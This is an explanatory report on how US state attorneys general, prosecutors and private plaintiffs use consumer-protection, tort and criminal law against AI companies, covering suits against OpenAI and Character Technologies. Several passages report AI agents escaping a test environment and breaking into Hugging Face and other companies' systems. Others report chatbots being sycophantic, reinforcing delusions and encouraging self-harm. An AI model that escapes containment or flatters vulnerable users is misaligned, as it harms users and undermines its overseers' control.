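# Using state enforcement and tort lawsuits in place of AI-specific legislation in the United States

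## What does it mean to govern AI with laws that already exist?

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on artificial intelligence. Some states have passed AI laws, but much of the legal pressure on AI companies comes from laws that mostly predate commercial chatbots: statutes against deceptive business practices, criminal codes, and tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which an injured person can claim money from whoever caused the injury. State attorneys general (AGs), the chief legal officers of the states, bring some of the cases under these laws, and prosecutors and private plaintiffs can bring others.

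A generally applicable law covers all businesses or persons and does not single out AI. An AI-specific statute puts duties on people because they develop or use AI. Laws also differ in timing. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must satisfy before or while it acts, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Ex post liability imposes payment or punishment after a harm or a violation. AI-specific statutes tend to set rules in advance, and suits under older law tend to follow an injury, but there are exceptions.

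### One conversation under two kinds of law

Suppose a fifteen-year-old in California talks every evening with a companion chatbot. The teenager mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot replies with dangerous advice.

California has an AI-specific statute for this situation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from letting its chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, by default, send a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis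 referrals it made. These duties apply before the teenager starts using the chatbot. The statute also works ex post, because a person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second California law, named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the law will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots, require safety plans, and oblige operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported it. An earlier version contained a broader ex ante requirement than a list of features. According to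 a committee analysis from the California Legislature, operators would have had to assess the child-safety risks of their design every year and document what they did about them.

If the teenager lives in a state with no chatbot law, no rule specifically requires the company to write a protocol or interrupt a long session. The company still owes its users reasonable care in many circumstances, but it may learn what that care required only after an injury, when a judge or jury decides. The parents can sue over the harm. The attorney general can compare the company's advertising with the chatbot's behaviour and sue if the company falsely claimed the product was safe for teenagers.

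The two systems overlap even inside California. Senate Bill 243 requires a protocol for preventing self-harm content, and a single failure of a properly maintained protocol does not obviously violate the bill's wording. A company could comply and still face a suit for carelessness, because the legislature made the new duties "cumulative" to those under other law. A company with no protocol, by contrast, violates the statute from its first day in business, before anyone has been injured and can sue under it. The attorney general could probably act even then, because California's general unfair competition law treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

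### Who can bring a case

A state attorney general sues on behalf of the public. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, and the office can usually demand documents from a company before filing a case. Its main tool is the UDAP statute, a state law against unfair or deceptive acts and practices. In most states, the attorney general must show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers or that a practice was unfair under the statute, but need not prove that any particular consumer relied on it or lost money. The ordinary civil standard of proof applies, which is more likely than not. A court can then issue an injunction and impose civil penalties, which legislatures usually cap per violation. California's unfair competition law sets the cap at $2,500, but the total can be large when many users saw a misleading statement. Courts can often order refunds too. Many cases end earlier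 in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce.

Attorneys general can also sue under public nuisance, a looser theory that covers unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. The state has to connect the company's conduct to a widespread harm, and it asks the court to make the company end the harm and sometimes pay to repair it.

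Criminal charges usually come from a local district attorney, although in some states the attorney general can prosecute as well. The prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, which for most serious crimes includes a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. A chatbot cannot be a defendant, so the prosecutor has to find that state of mind in a person, or attribute an employee's state of mind to the company. The office of Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul touched on this difficulty after OpenAI acknowledged in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the office observed that the same acts by a human "would have likely constituted criminal conduct," which leaves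 open whether anyone committed a crime when the agents did them. A convicted individual can go to prison, while a convicted company pays a fine and may have to operate under a court's supervision.

An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, can sue for damages in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an actual injury. Product liability, the law that makes sellers answer for injuries from defective products, focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The plaintiff must show that a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury. In both kinds of case, the standard of proof is again more likely than not. Successful plaintiffs recover medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for suffering,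 and juries can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. In the teenager's case, the parents would have to answer the argument that their child was already in danger before the conversation began.

All three cases can proceed over the same conversation. Penalties and fines go mostly to government, while damages go to the family. Only a private suit is designed to compensate the family for its loss, and only a criminal case can put an executive in prison.

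### How state and federal law fit together

Most of the law described so far is state law, and cases under it often begin in state court. A company can frequently move a private suit to federal court when the parties come from different states, but the federal judge still applies state law to the injury claim. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also find preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or where Congress meant to regulate a whole field exclusively. Congress can instead preserve certain state laws or claims through a provision called a savings clause. In a filing with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from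 other states compared two federal statutes. Congress expressly barred states from imposing their own smoking-and-health rules on the advertising of properly labelled cigarette packs, but it put no such bar in the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices nationally. Because there is no comprehensive federal AI statute, AI companies have less basis for arguing that federal law displaces a state claim, though they can still invoke older laws. The best known is Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide.

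### What attorneys general have said since 2024

Attorneys general say they are taking this route because Congress has not acted. When the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah launched an AI task force in November 2025, North Carolina's Jeff Jackson said, as PYMNTS reported, "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait." PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice*, a trade-press survey from July 2026, cited a count of more than 250 AI bills introduced in state legislatures by mid-2025. But bills have no force until they pass, and those that passed covered different things in different states. An attorney general whose state already had a statute against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) could use it immediately.

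The first to spell this out was Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, in April 2024. The law firm Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024) described her advisory as the first guidance of its kind from a state attorney general. Campbell's position, in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*, was that existing law applies to AI to the same extent as to any other product. She then listed practices that she considered unfair or deceptive:

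- advertising a function that an AI system does not have;
- supplying a system that is defective or impractical for its advertised purpose;
- making untested claims that a system is as accurate as a human, free from bias or safe from malicious use;
- selling a system that works in testing but is not robust enough for real-world conditions;
- using deepfakes, cloned voices or chatbots to defraud people.

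She added that AI that discriminates based on a protected characteristic violates the state's anti-discrimination law, and that such a violation can itself count as an unfair practice.

An advisory like this has limited legal force because it only tells companies how the enforcer reads the law, and a court can read it differently. Campbell relied on Massachusetts decisions that treat the consumer-protection statute as flexible, but none of those she cited concerned an AI system. In one, about the state's handgun regulations, the court said that a performance failure is particularly unfair when the average user cannot detect the danger. That reasoning fits AI fairly well, since few parents can inspect a language model. Campbell's office later acted on the same theory. In July 2025 it settled, for $2.5 million according to PYMNTS, with a student-loan company that it accused of using AI models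 with higher denial rates for Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the company settled, no court had to decide whether her reading was right.

Other states followed. In January 2025 California's Rob Bonta issued two advisories, one of them for health care, and said that "the fifth-largest economy in the world is not the wild west", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025). Bonta also pointed to new AI laws that had just taken effect in the state, so even this early guidance combined old and new law. The law firm Koley Jessen's *State Attorneys General Provide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Under Existing Data Privacy* lists New Jersey and Oregon among the states with similar guidance. In February 2026 William Tong of Connecticut published a memorandum on civil rights, privacy, unfair trade and antitrust law. Tong acknowledged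 the memorandum's limits, writing that it "focuses on the past and present, as it must", as quoted in the privacy group EPIC's *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026).

Attorneys general from both parties have acted together on child safety. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies about harmful chatbots. The Connecticut Attorney General's list of signatories includes Alabama, Idaho and Wyoming as well as New York and Illinois. They objected to companies using residents, "especially children, as guinea pigs".

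The joint position of July 2026 is harder to identify. CLEAR's *US attorneys general*, a news item from an association of professional regulators, refers to a joint statement that existing laws already govern AI, but names no signatory. The signed joint document from that month is the July 31 filing to the FTC, which Campbell submitted with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia. It responds to a policy statement that the FTC drafted after a December 2025 executive order directed against state AI laws. In the draft, the FTC argued that consumers expect AI systems to give the best output they can, so a developer who adjusts a model to satisfy a state anti-discrimination law may be deceiving them, and the FTC Act may therefore preempt that state law.

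The attorneys general replied that developers always shape outputs, through their choice of training data and later tuning, and that customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. They also argued that the FTC cannot declare state law preempted through a policy statement, because that decision belongs to Congress or the courts. They wrote that state consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws had consistently applied to new technologies, including software, and that "AI is no different." The attorneys general are defending their own powers, and their filing is mostly about bias and accuracy rather than physical injury. Suits that eight states have brought against OpenAI should give courts a chance to rule on how far these laws apply to AI.

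### Substitute or complement

The claim that existing law covers AI can support two different conclusions. One is that existing law can substitute for AI legislation, so legislatures do not need to write anything new if attorneys general and plaintiffs enforce current law vigorously. The other is that existing law can complement AI legislation by doing something useful that a new statute alone would not, so Congress should leave existing law in place when it legislates.

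The attorneys general have mostly argued for the second conclusion, though an opponent of new rules can quote the advisories in favour of the first. In a letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, the Illinois Attorney General and a coalition of colleagues said that state consumer-protection laws apply to AI, but also asked congressional leaders for federal protections. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress. According to the Illinois Attorney General, they wanted federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, with the states keeping their ability to oversee the industry. This request suggests that they did not think their existing powers were enough.

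A serious harm that no plaintiff can take to court, or that reaches court only when it is too late to repair, is strong evidence against the claim that existing law can substitute for AI-specific legislation, but little evidence against the claim that it can complement it. The complement claim is weaker if older law adds expense without adding safety, or gives companies incentives that conflict with the new statute. In the teenager's case, existing law would be a substitute only if the prospect of being sued made companies build something like California's crisis protocol without being ordered to. To be a complement, it only has to leave the family with a claim when a company that built the protocol was careless in some other way.

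## How do state attorneys general build cases against AI companies?

The threat of a lawsuit changes what a company builds only if the plaintiff could win and losing would cost more than building a safer product. For a state attorney general, both conditions usually depend on the state's unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) statute. An attorney general has to prove less under this statute than under tort law, and the penalty can be trivial or enormous depending on how a judge counts violations.

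### From an incident to a complaint

A case tends to begin with outside information, such as a parent's complaint, a news report or a private lawsuit. When Iowa sued OpenAI in October 2026, its petition cited suits by bereaved parents. One family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and another alleges that it told their teenage son a fatal combination of drugs was safe, as Opsahl reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026).

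Attorneys general often write to a company before they use any legal power. In December 2025, 42 of them sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. They objected to sycophantic output, which they defined as output that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users or feeding their anger, and to delusional output, which they defined as false or likely to mislead. According to Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, they wanted the companies to test for such outputs, warn users, admit outside auditors and have a way to recall a harmful model. They asked for commitments by January 16, 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that OpenAI said it shared the concerns, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined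 to comment.

A company can ignore a letter like this without breaking any law. But the letter may matter later, because in some states civil penalties require proof that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that received the letter would struggle to claim that nobody had raised the problem, though it could still argue that the attorneys general were wrong.

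The next step is an investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that a court can enforce. On June 12, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James served one on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). One office leads such an investigation and builds a single record that every member can use (legal blogger theinnovationattorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

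State attorneys general can read a company's test results and staff emails before deciding whether to sue, which gives them an advantage over private plaintiffs. A family normally sees no internal documents until it has filed a case, and often not until a judge has refused to dismiss it. In a case about safety claims, these documents may be the best evidence because they show what the company believed while it was advertising.

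Some attorneys general have sued without waiting for them. Florida sued OpenAI eleven days before the coalition's subpoena, and eight more states sued in October. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, that those eight suits draw on the same limited body of evidence, mostly chat logs and whistleblower accounts.

The suit starts with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the company would have broken the law. If the judge allows the case to continue, the two sides exchange documents, question witnesses under oath, and settle or go to trial.

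Attorneys general usually prefer to sue in their own state's courts. Iowa's Brenna Bird said she filed in state court because her authority comes from Iowa's consumer law. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers told reporters, according to Opsahl, that he wanted "Nebraska parents" on the jury that decides what happened in Nebraska. Florida disclaimed all federal claims in its complaint, and its case has returned to state court after a period in federal court.

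### What counts as deceptive or unfair

The wording of state laws on unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) varies, but most states recognise unfairness and deception as separate violations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out the tests for both and cites the Florida decisions behind them.

In Florida, a statement, omission or business practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that consumer worse off. One of the statements Florida challenges is OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To prove that this statement was deceptive, the state has to show how a reasonable parent would understand it and that the product did not match that understanding.

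Proving that a company's safety claim was false is harder than it looks. Parents understand that a car sold as safe can still crash. If OpenAI can persuade a court that "safe by default" meant only that certain filters are switched on for teenagers, a handful of terrible conversations would not make the statement false. Evidence that the filters often failed, or that staff knew of a specific weakness, would be much more damaging. Vague boasts are even harder to challenge, because courts treat them as puffery and assume that reasonable people do not rely on them. Florida objects to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a judge could easily consider puffery.

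A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Florida courts have used two tests for unfairness. Under the older, looser test, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. Under the newer test, which comes from federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida says OpenAI's conduct meets both tests.

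The last part of the newer test could decide a chatbot case. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). If the court weighs all of those benefits against the injuries, the state may well lose. The state will do better if the court weighs one design choice at a time, such as letting a ten-year-old use ChatGPT by typing in a false birthday, which has no obvious benefit.

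Neither test usually requires the state to prove that a particular person was injured. Arizona's statute, for example, applies to deception "whether or not any person has in fact been misled". This is because the attorney general is trying to stop and punish a practice, and an advertisement can be false even if no customer has believed it yet.

This matters in chatbot cases, where causation is often the weakest part of the plaintiff's case. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, predicted that OpenAI will argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. That argument could work against a wrongful-death claim, but it does little to rebut a claim that the company misled every parent in the state about its safeguards. It becomes relevant again if the state adds a negligence claim or seeks money for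 injured residents. It also matters to an unfairness claim, because the state still has to show substantial injury to consumers in general, even if it never has to prove what caused one teenager's death.

### How a judge counts violations

Suppose a company runs one advertising campaign that calls its chatbot safe for teenagers. In one state, 200,000 people see the campaign and use the chatbot, and a court finds the campaign deceptive. The state's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The maximum penalty is $10,000 if the court counts the campaign as one violation, but $2 billion if it counts one violation for each user.

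Florida and Arizona both cap the penalty for a violation at $10,000, and both require the violation to be wilful. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not actually know. California's cap is lower, at $2,500, but the state does not have to prove wilfulness.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in Arizona or Florida | Maximum in California |
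|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign | 1 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Each of 40 different advertisements | 40 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Each user who saw the campaign | 200,000 | $2 billion | $500 million |

California's false advertising law allows a further $2,500 for the same conduct, so the California figures could double.

Legislatures rarely define what counts as one violation for calculating penalties, so judges decide. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about encyclopedia salesmen, California's Supreme Court counted the people who heard the sales pitch rather than the lies in it. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures and instructions, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each.

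An Arkansas case over the antipsychotic drug Risperdal shows how much a penalty depends on what is counted as a violation. In 2012 a judge penalised a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary under two statutes. Under the Medicaid fraud law, the judge counted nearly 239,000 prescriptions at $5,000 each, which came to about $1.2 billion. Under the consumer-protection law, the judge counted about 4,500 letters to doctors at $2,500 each, which came to about $11 million. The state's Supreme Court threw out both awards in 2014 because the Medicaid law did not cover the company's conduct and the trial judge had admitted improper evidence on the consumer claim. Neither reason concerned how the violations were counted.

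In the most relevant recent award, a New Mexico jury set $375 million in civil penalties against Meta in 2026 for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. New Mexico's cap is $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations. But a court would be unlikely to order the full $2 billion in the example above. Judges can set penalties below the cap and usually weigh the seriousness of the conduct and the company's wealth, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. The $2 billion figure matters more in settlement talks, where the company has to consider the worst possible outcome and neither side knows how the judge will count violations.

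The state can seek an injunction as well as a penalty, and what the injunction requires can depend on whether the state proves deception or unfairness. A company that deceived people about safety can comply with a narrow injunction by changing only its advertising. If the practice itself is unfair, the company has to change it. An attorney general who wants to change the chatbots themselves therefore needs to win on unfairness or negotiate a consent judgment that covers design.

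### The first AI cases

The earliest state cases ended in settlements with modest terms. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often it made a serious mistake by inventing information) of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office said the figure was probably inaccurate. This was a typical deception case because the company had published a number that the state could check. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about known risks.

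Massachusetts's 2025 settlement with the student-loan company Earnest Operations was about conduct rather than advertising. The state objected, among other things, that Earnest scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also denied wrongdoing. Besides paying, it agreed to test its models for unfair lending and report to the attorney general. Neither company had to defend its product in court, so the settlements show what two companies were willing to accept and set no precedent.

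Kentucky brought the first state suit against a companion chatbot in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers at a firm that defends companies in such cases, describes the claims. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies designed its characters to simulate friendship and trust, exposed minors to sexual conversations, and used age checks that children could easily get around. It also says some characters carried labels such as "psychologist" and "therapist". In one case, according to the complaint, a girl mentioned more than 50 times that she intended to kill herself, and the company neither told her parents nor tried to connect her with help.

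Kentucky's case against Character Technologies relies on the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws, among others. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the conduct. The case was pending when the article appeared in May. In October 2025, the company had announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats. If that worked, there would be less conduct for an injunction to stop, but a penalty could still cover the earlier period.

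Pennsylvania took a narrower approach to the same company. In May 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, rather than the attorney general, sued over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The suit relies on the state's medical licensing law and seeks an order to stop the practice. The state doesn't need to prove that the advice was bad, because pretending to hold a licence is itself the violation. But such an order would still let the company offer the same conversations without the fake credentials.

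Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed on June 1, 2026, is much broader, with ten counts. Four are under the state's UDAP statute, for unfairness, unconscionable conduct, deception and collecting children's data. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

A state can enforce a federal standard without bringing a federal claim, as Florida does in its count about children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. Florida's statute treats a violation of any law against unfair practices as itself an unfair practice, so Florida alleges that OpenAI broke the federal rules while stating that it is enforcing only Florida law. It says that children can enter false birth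 dates and that ChatGPT collects data from people without accounts.

The tort counts are riskier. Usually the injured person brings a negligence or product liability claim. Florida says its attorney general may bring one whenever the public interest requires it, and asks for damages for harm to the state and its citizens. OpenAI can argue that a state is not the right party to recover for its residents' injuries. These counts also raise the causation problem that the UDAP counts avoid. The nuisance count relies on a broader definition, since Florida says a nuisance is any annoyance to the community or harm to public health.

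Florida also has to connect Altman personally to the conduct. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features to release and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. If a court agrees, he could owe penalties himself, which creates a different incentive from a fine that shareholders pay.

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, triple and punitive damages, and orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without parental consent. In September it also asked for a temporary injunction. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* listed that request as undecided.

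### The eight suits of October 14, 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own courts. Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general. Kansas's Kris Kobach said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress. Members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills, most of which had not received a committee vote.

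The states share the basic allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others, while OpenAI told the public it was safe. The states also object to the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

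Arizona relies entirely on its consumer-protection law, and Zweifel-Keegan set out its five theories. They are not equally strong.

1. *OpenAI made false statements* about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store age ratings. This is the most conventional theory. Human oversight and age ratings are fairly specific subjects, so the state can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The company's likely free-speech defence is also weak here, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

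2. *OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns"*, meaning designs that steer people against their own interests. Arizona's examples are a humanlike manner and sycophancy, which it says foster dependence. Arizona's statute covers omissions only if the company left out an important fact and intended people to rely on its absence. An internal document that linked flattery to longer sessions would help a lot. OpenAI can point out that it publicly admitted in April 2025 that a version of GPT-4o had become too agreeable, though users who had already come to depend on it might not have seen the notice.

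3. *OpenAI unfairly sold a dangerous and addictive product* without adequate age checks or testing. This theory reaches the design, so it could lead to the changes that the states say they want. It also invites the court to weigh ChatGPT's benefits, and OpenAI will probably argue that the chatbot's answers are protected speech.

4. *OpenAI unfairly offered professional advice* that was "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". The theory covers medicine, law and accounting. The injury from bad medical advice can be severe. But many people ask ChatGPT about a symptom because they cannot afford or quickly reach a doctor, and a court would have to count what they gain.

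5. *OpenAI deceived consumers about its security* by failing to contain the agents it was testing and hiding the resulting break-ins. A ChatGPT user in Phoenix suffered no obvious harm when an agent entered another company's computers. Arizona would have to argue that OpenAI's statements about safety covered its research too, and that this mattered to people choosing a chatbot. Of the five, this theory stretches consumer law the furthest.

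The other complaints differ mainly because state laws differ. Arkansas adds claims for negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and a claim under its own privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana relies on a privacy law that bars companies from using design features that significantly extend a minor's time online without consent. Iowa emphasises older residents because its law allows higher penalties when they are the victims.

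OpenAI responded that it has parental controls, break reminders and special protections for minors, and that it wants industry-wide policies rather than policies for one company. It had released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and AsiaOne pointed out that every incident in the complaints may have happened before then. If so, the release would not excuse past violations, but it would give a judge less reason to order changes. The states doubt that the new version is much safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the version's protections did not work as intended.

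All eight cases are at an early stage. In November, California brought a similar suit that also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI may invoke Section 230 in some of these cases, although that law is a poor fit for claims about OpenAI's own advertising.

### Can an AI company commit a crime?

In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general also raised the possibility of criminal charges. They noted that many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide, and wrote that developers "may be held accountable for the outputs" of their products. None of this is absurd, but the attorneys general left out the hardest step in the argument.

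The rules for attributing an employee's state of mind to a company vary. Under the federal rule, which the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company is guilty if any employee commits a crime on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Many states require more proof, drawing on the Model Penal Code, a template that legal scholars wrote for legislatures. For most serious crimes, the Code requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. A few courts have added together what different employees knew, so that a company can be treated as knowing something that no single employee did, but others have refused to.

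The required state of mind depends on the crime. Murder usually requires intent to kill or something close to it. Helping another person commit a crime generally requires intending the crime to succeed. Reckless homicide requires that the defendant knew of a serious and unjustifiable risk of death and took it anyway. Criminal negligence, the lowest of these standards, covers a person who failed to notice such a risk when any reasonable person would have.

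A person can be convicted of a crime for words alone. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge found Michelle Carter guilty of involuntary manslaughter because she had told her boyfriend, over the phone, to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide. She knew where he was and what would happen. If a chatbot wrote the same thing, probably no one at the company would have known about the conversation. The engineers did not write the sentence, and they may have trained the model to avoid it. A prosecutor also cannot attribute the model's state of mind, if it has one, to the company, because the law does not treat a model as an employee.

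That leaves a prosecutor with two options. One is to find a person at the company who knew what a particular user was planning. OpenAI staff, for example, flagged the account of the person who later carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the company banned the account months before the attack without telling the police. But knowing about a danger is not the same as wanting the crime to happen, and people generally have no legal duty to report one. The other is to set the conversation aside and charge the company over its decision to release a product it knew could kill people.

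In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. A year later Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, accusing it of facilitating the shooting, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Uthmeier said the investigation began after state prosecutors reviewed chat logs. In late September 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the investigation as a search for possible charges.

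Florida law punishes a person who aids or counsels a crime as if that person had committed it. But Florida courts require that the helper intended the crime to happen, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting. Manslaughter by culpable negligence is a more plausible charge, since it requires reckless disregard for human life rather than intent. Florida already alleges something close to that in its civil suit, saying that OpenAI ignored its own scientists' warnings. In a criminal case, the state would have to prove recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt and persuade a jury that the company caused deaths that another person allegedly chose to inflict.

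### Ford and PG&E

Prosecutors have charged companies with homicide over dangerous products and equipment before. In August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind in Indiana, and the car caught fire, killing three teenagers. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, on the theory that the company knew the fuel tank was dangerous and failed to fix it or warn people. The largest possible fine was $30,000, but a conviction would have badly damaged Ford's reputation and its defence of private lawsuits.

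The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. Much of the state's difficulty was that Indiana had only recently extended its reckless homicide law to such conduct, so the jury could not convict Ford for designing the car. It had to decide whether Ford had been reckless in the 41 days before the crash, when the company had already announced a recall. The judge excluded many of the internal documents about earlier Pintos. Ford also argued that the van was going so fast that passengers in other small cars would have died too.

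In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the California utility. The line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty, without a trial, to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. California's standard was criminal negligence, so prosecutors did not have to show that a manager had consciously accepted the risk. They also had a simple physical explanation of how the fire began. PG&E was in bankruptcy and had good reason to settle its liabilities quickly.

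The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, while PG&E agreed to pay fire victims about $13.5 billion in cash and stock through the bankruptcy. The district attorney did not charge any individual, so nobody went to prison. A successful homicide case against a company may therefore add little to the money it already has to pay, though a guilty plea to 84 deaths condemns the company in a way that a civil settlement does not.

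A chatbot case over a shooting would be closer to Ford's than to PG&E's, but harder than either because a gunman means to kill, unlike the van driver who hit the Pinto. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face resembles PG&E's case in that no outsider's decision came between the company's mistake and the harm. But computer-intrusion laws generally punish intentional or knowing access, so a company that carelessly lets an agent escape may not have committed that crime.

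In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies. Legislatures often pass new crimes that overlap with old ones because they want heavier punishments or a clearer rule, and a penalty of $3.5 million for 84 deaths is a good argument for heavier punishments. So his proposal isn't necessarily an admission that current law does not cover what ChatGPT allegedly did, though OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to suggest it is.

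How far the proposal concedes that existing law falls short depends mostly on the state of mind the new offence requires. If prosecutors still had to prove recklessness by someone in charge, the offence would mainly increase the penalty for conduct that manslaughter law can already reach. If they could convict a company without showing that anyone there knew of the danger or intended the harm, it would fill the gap that makes the Florida State University case difficult. Florida could not use either version for that shooting, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the act. Uthmeier would have to charge OpenAI under the law as it stood in April 2025, much as Indiana's prosecutor could not apply a new law to the design of a 1973 car.

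## What must an injured person prove to win against an AI developer?

A family suing an AI developer over a death must show that a chatbot caused the death, under rules that judges developed for car crashes, machinery and medicines. An attorney general who sues over a false safety claim can usually win without showing that the chatbot hurt any particular person.

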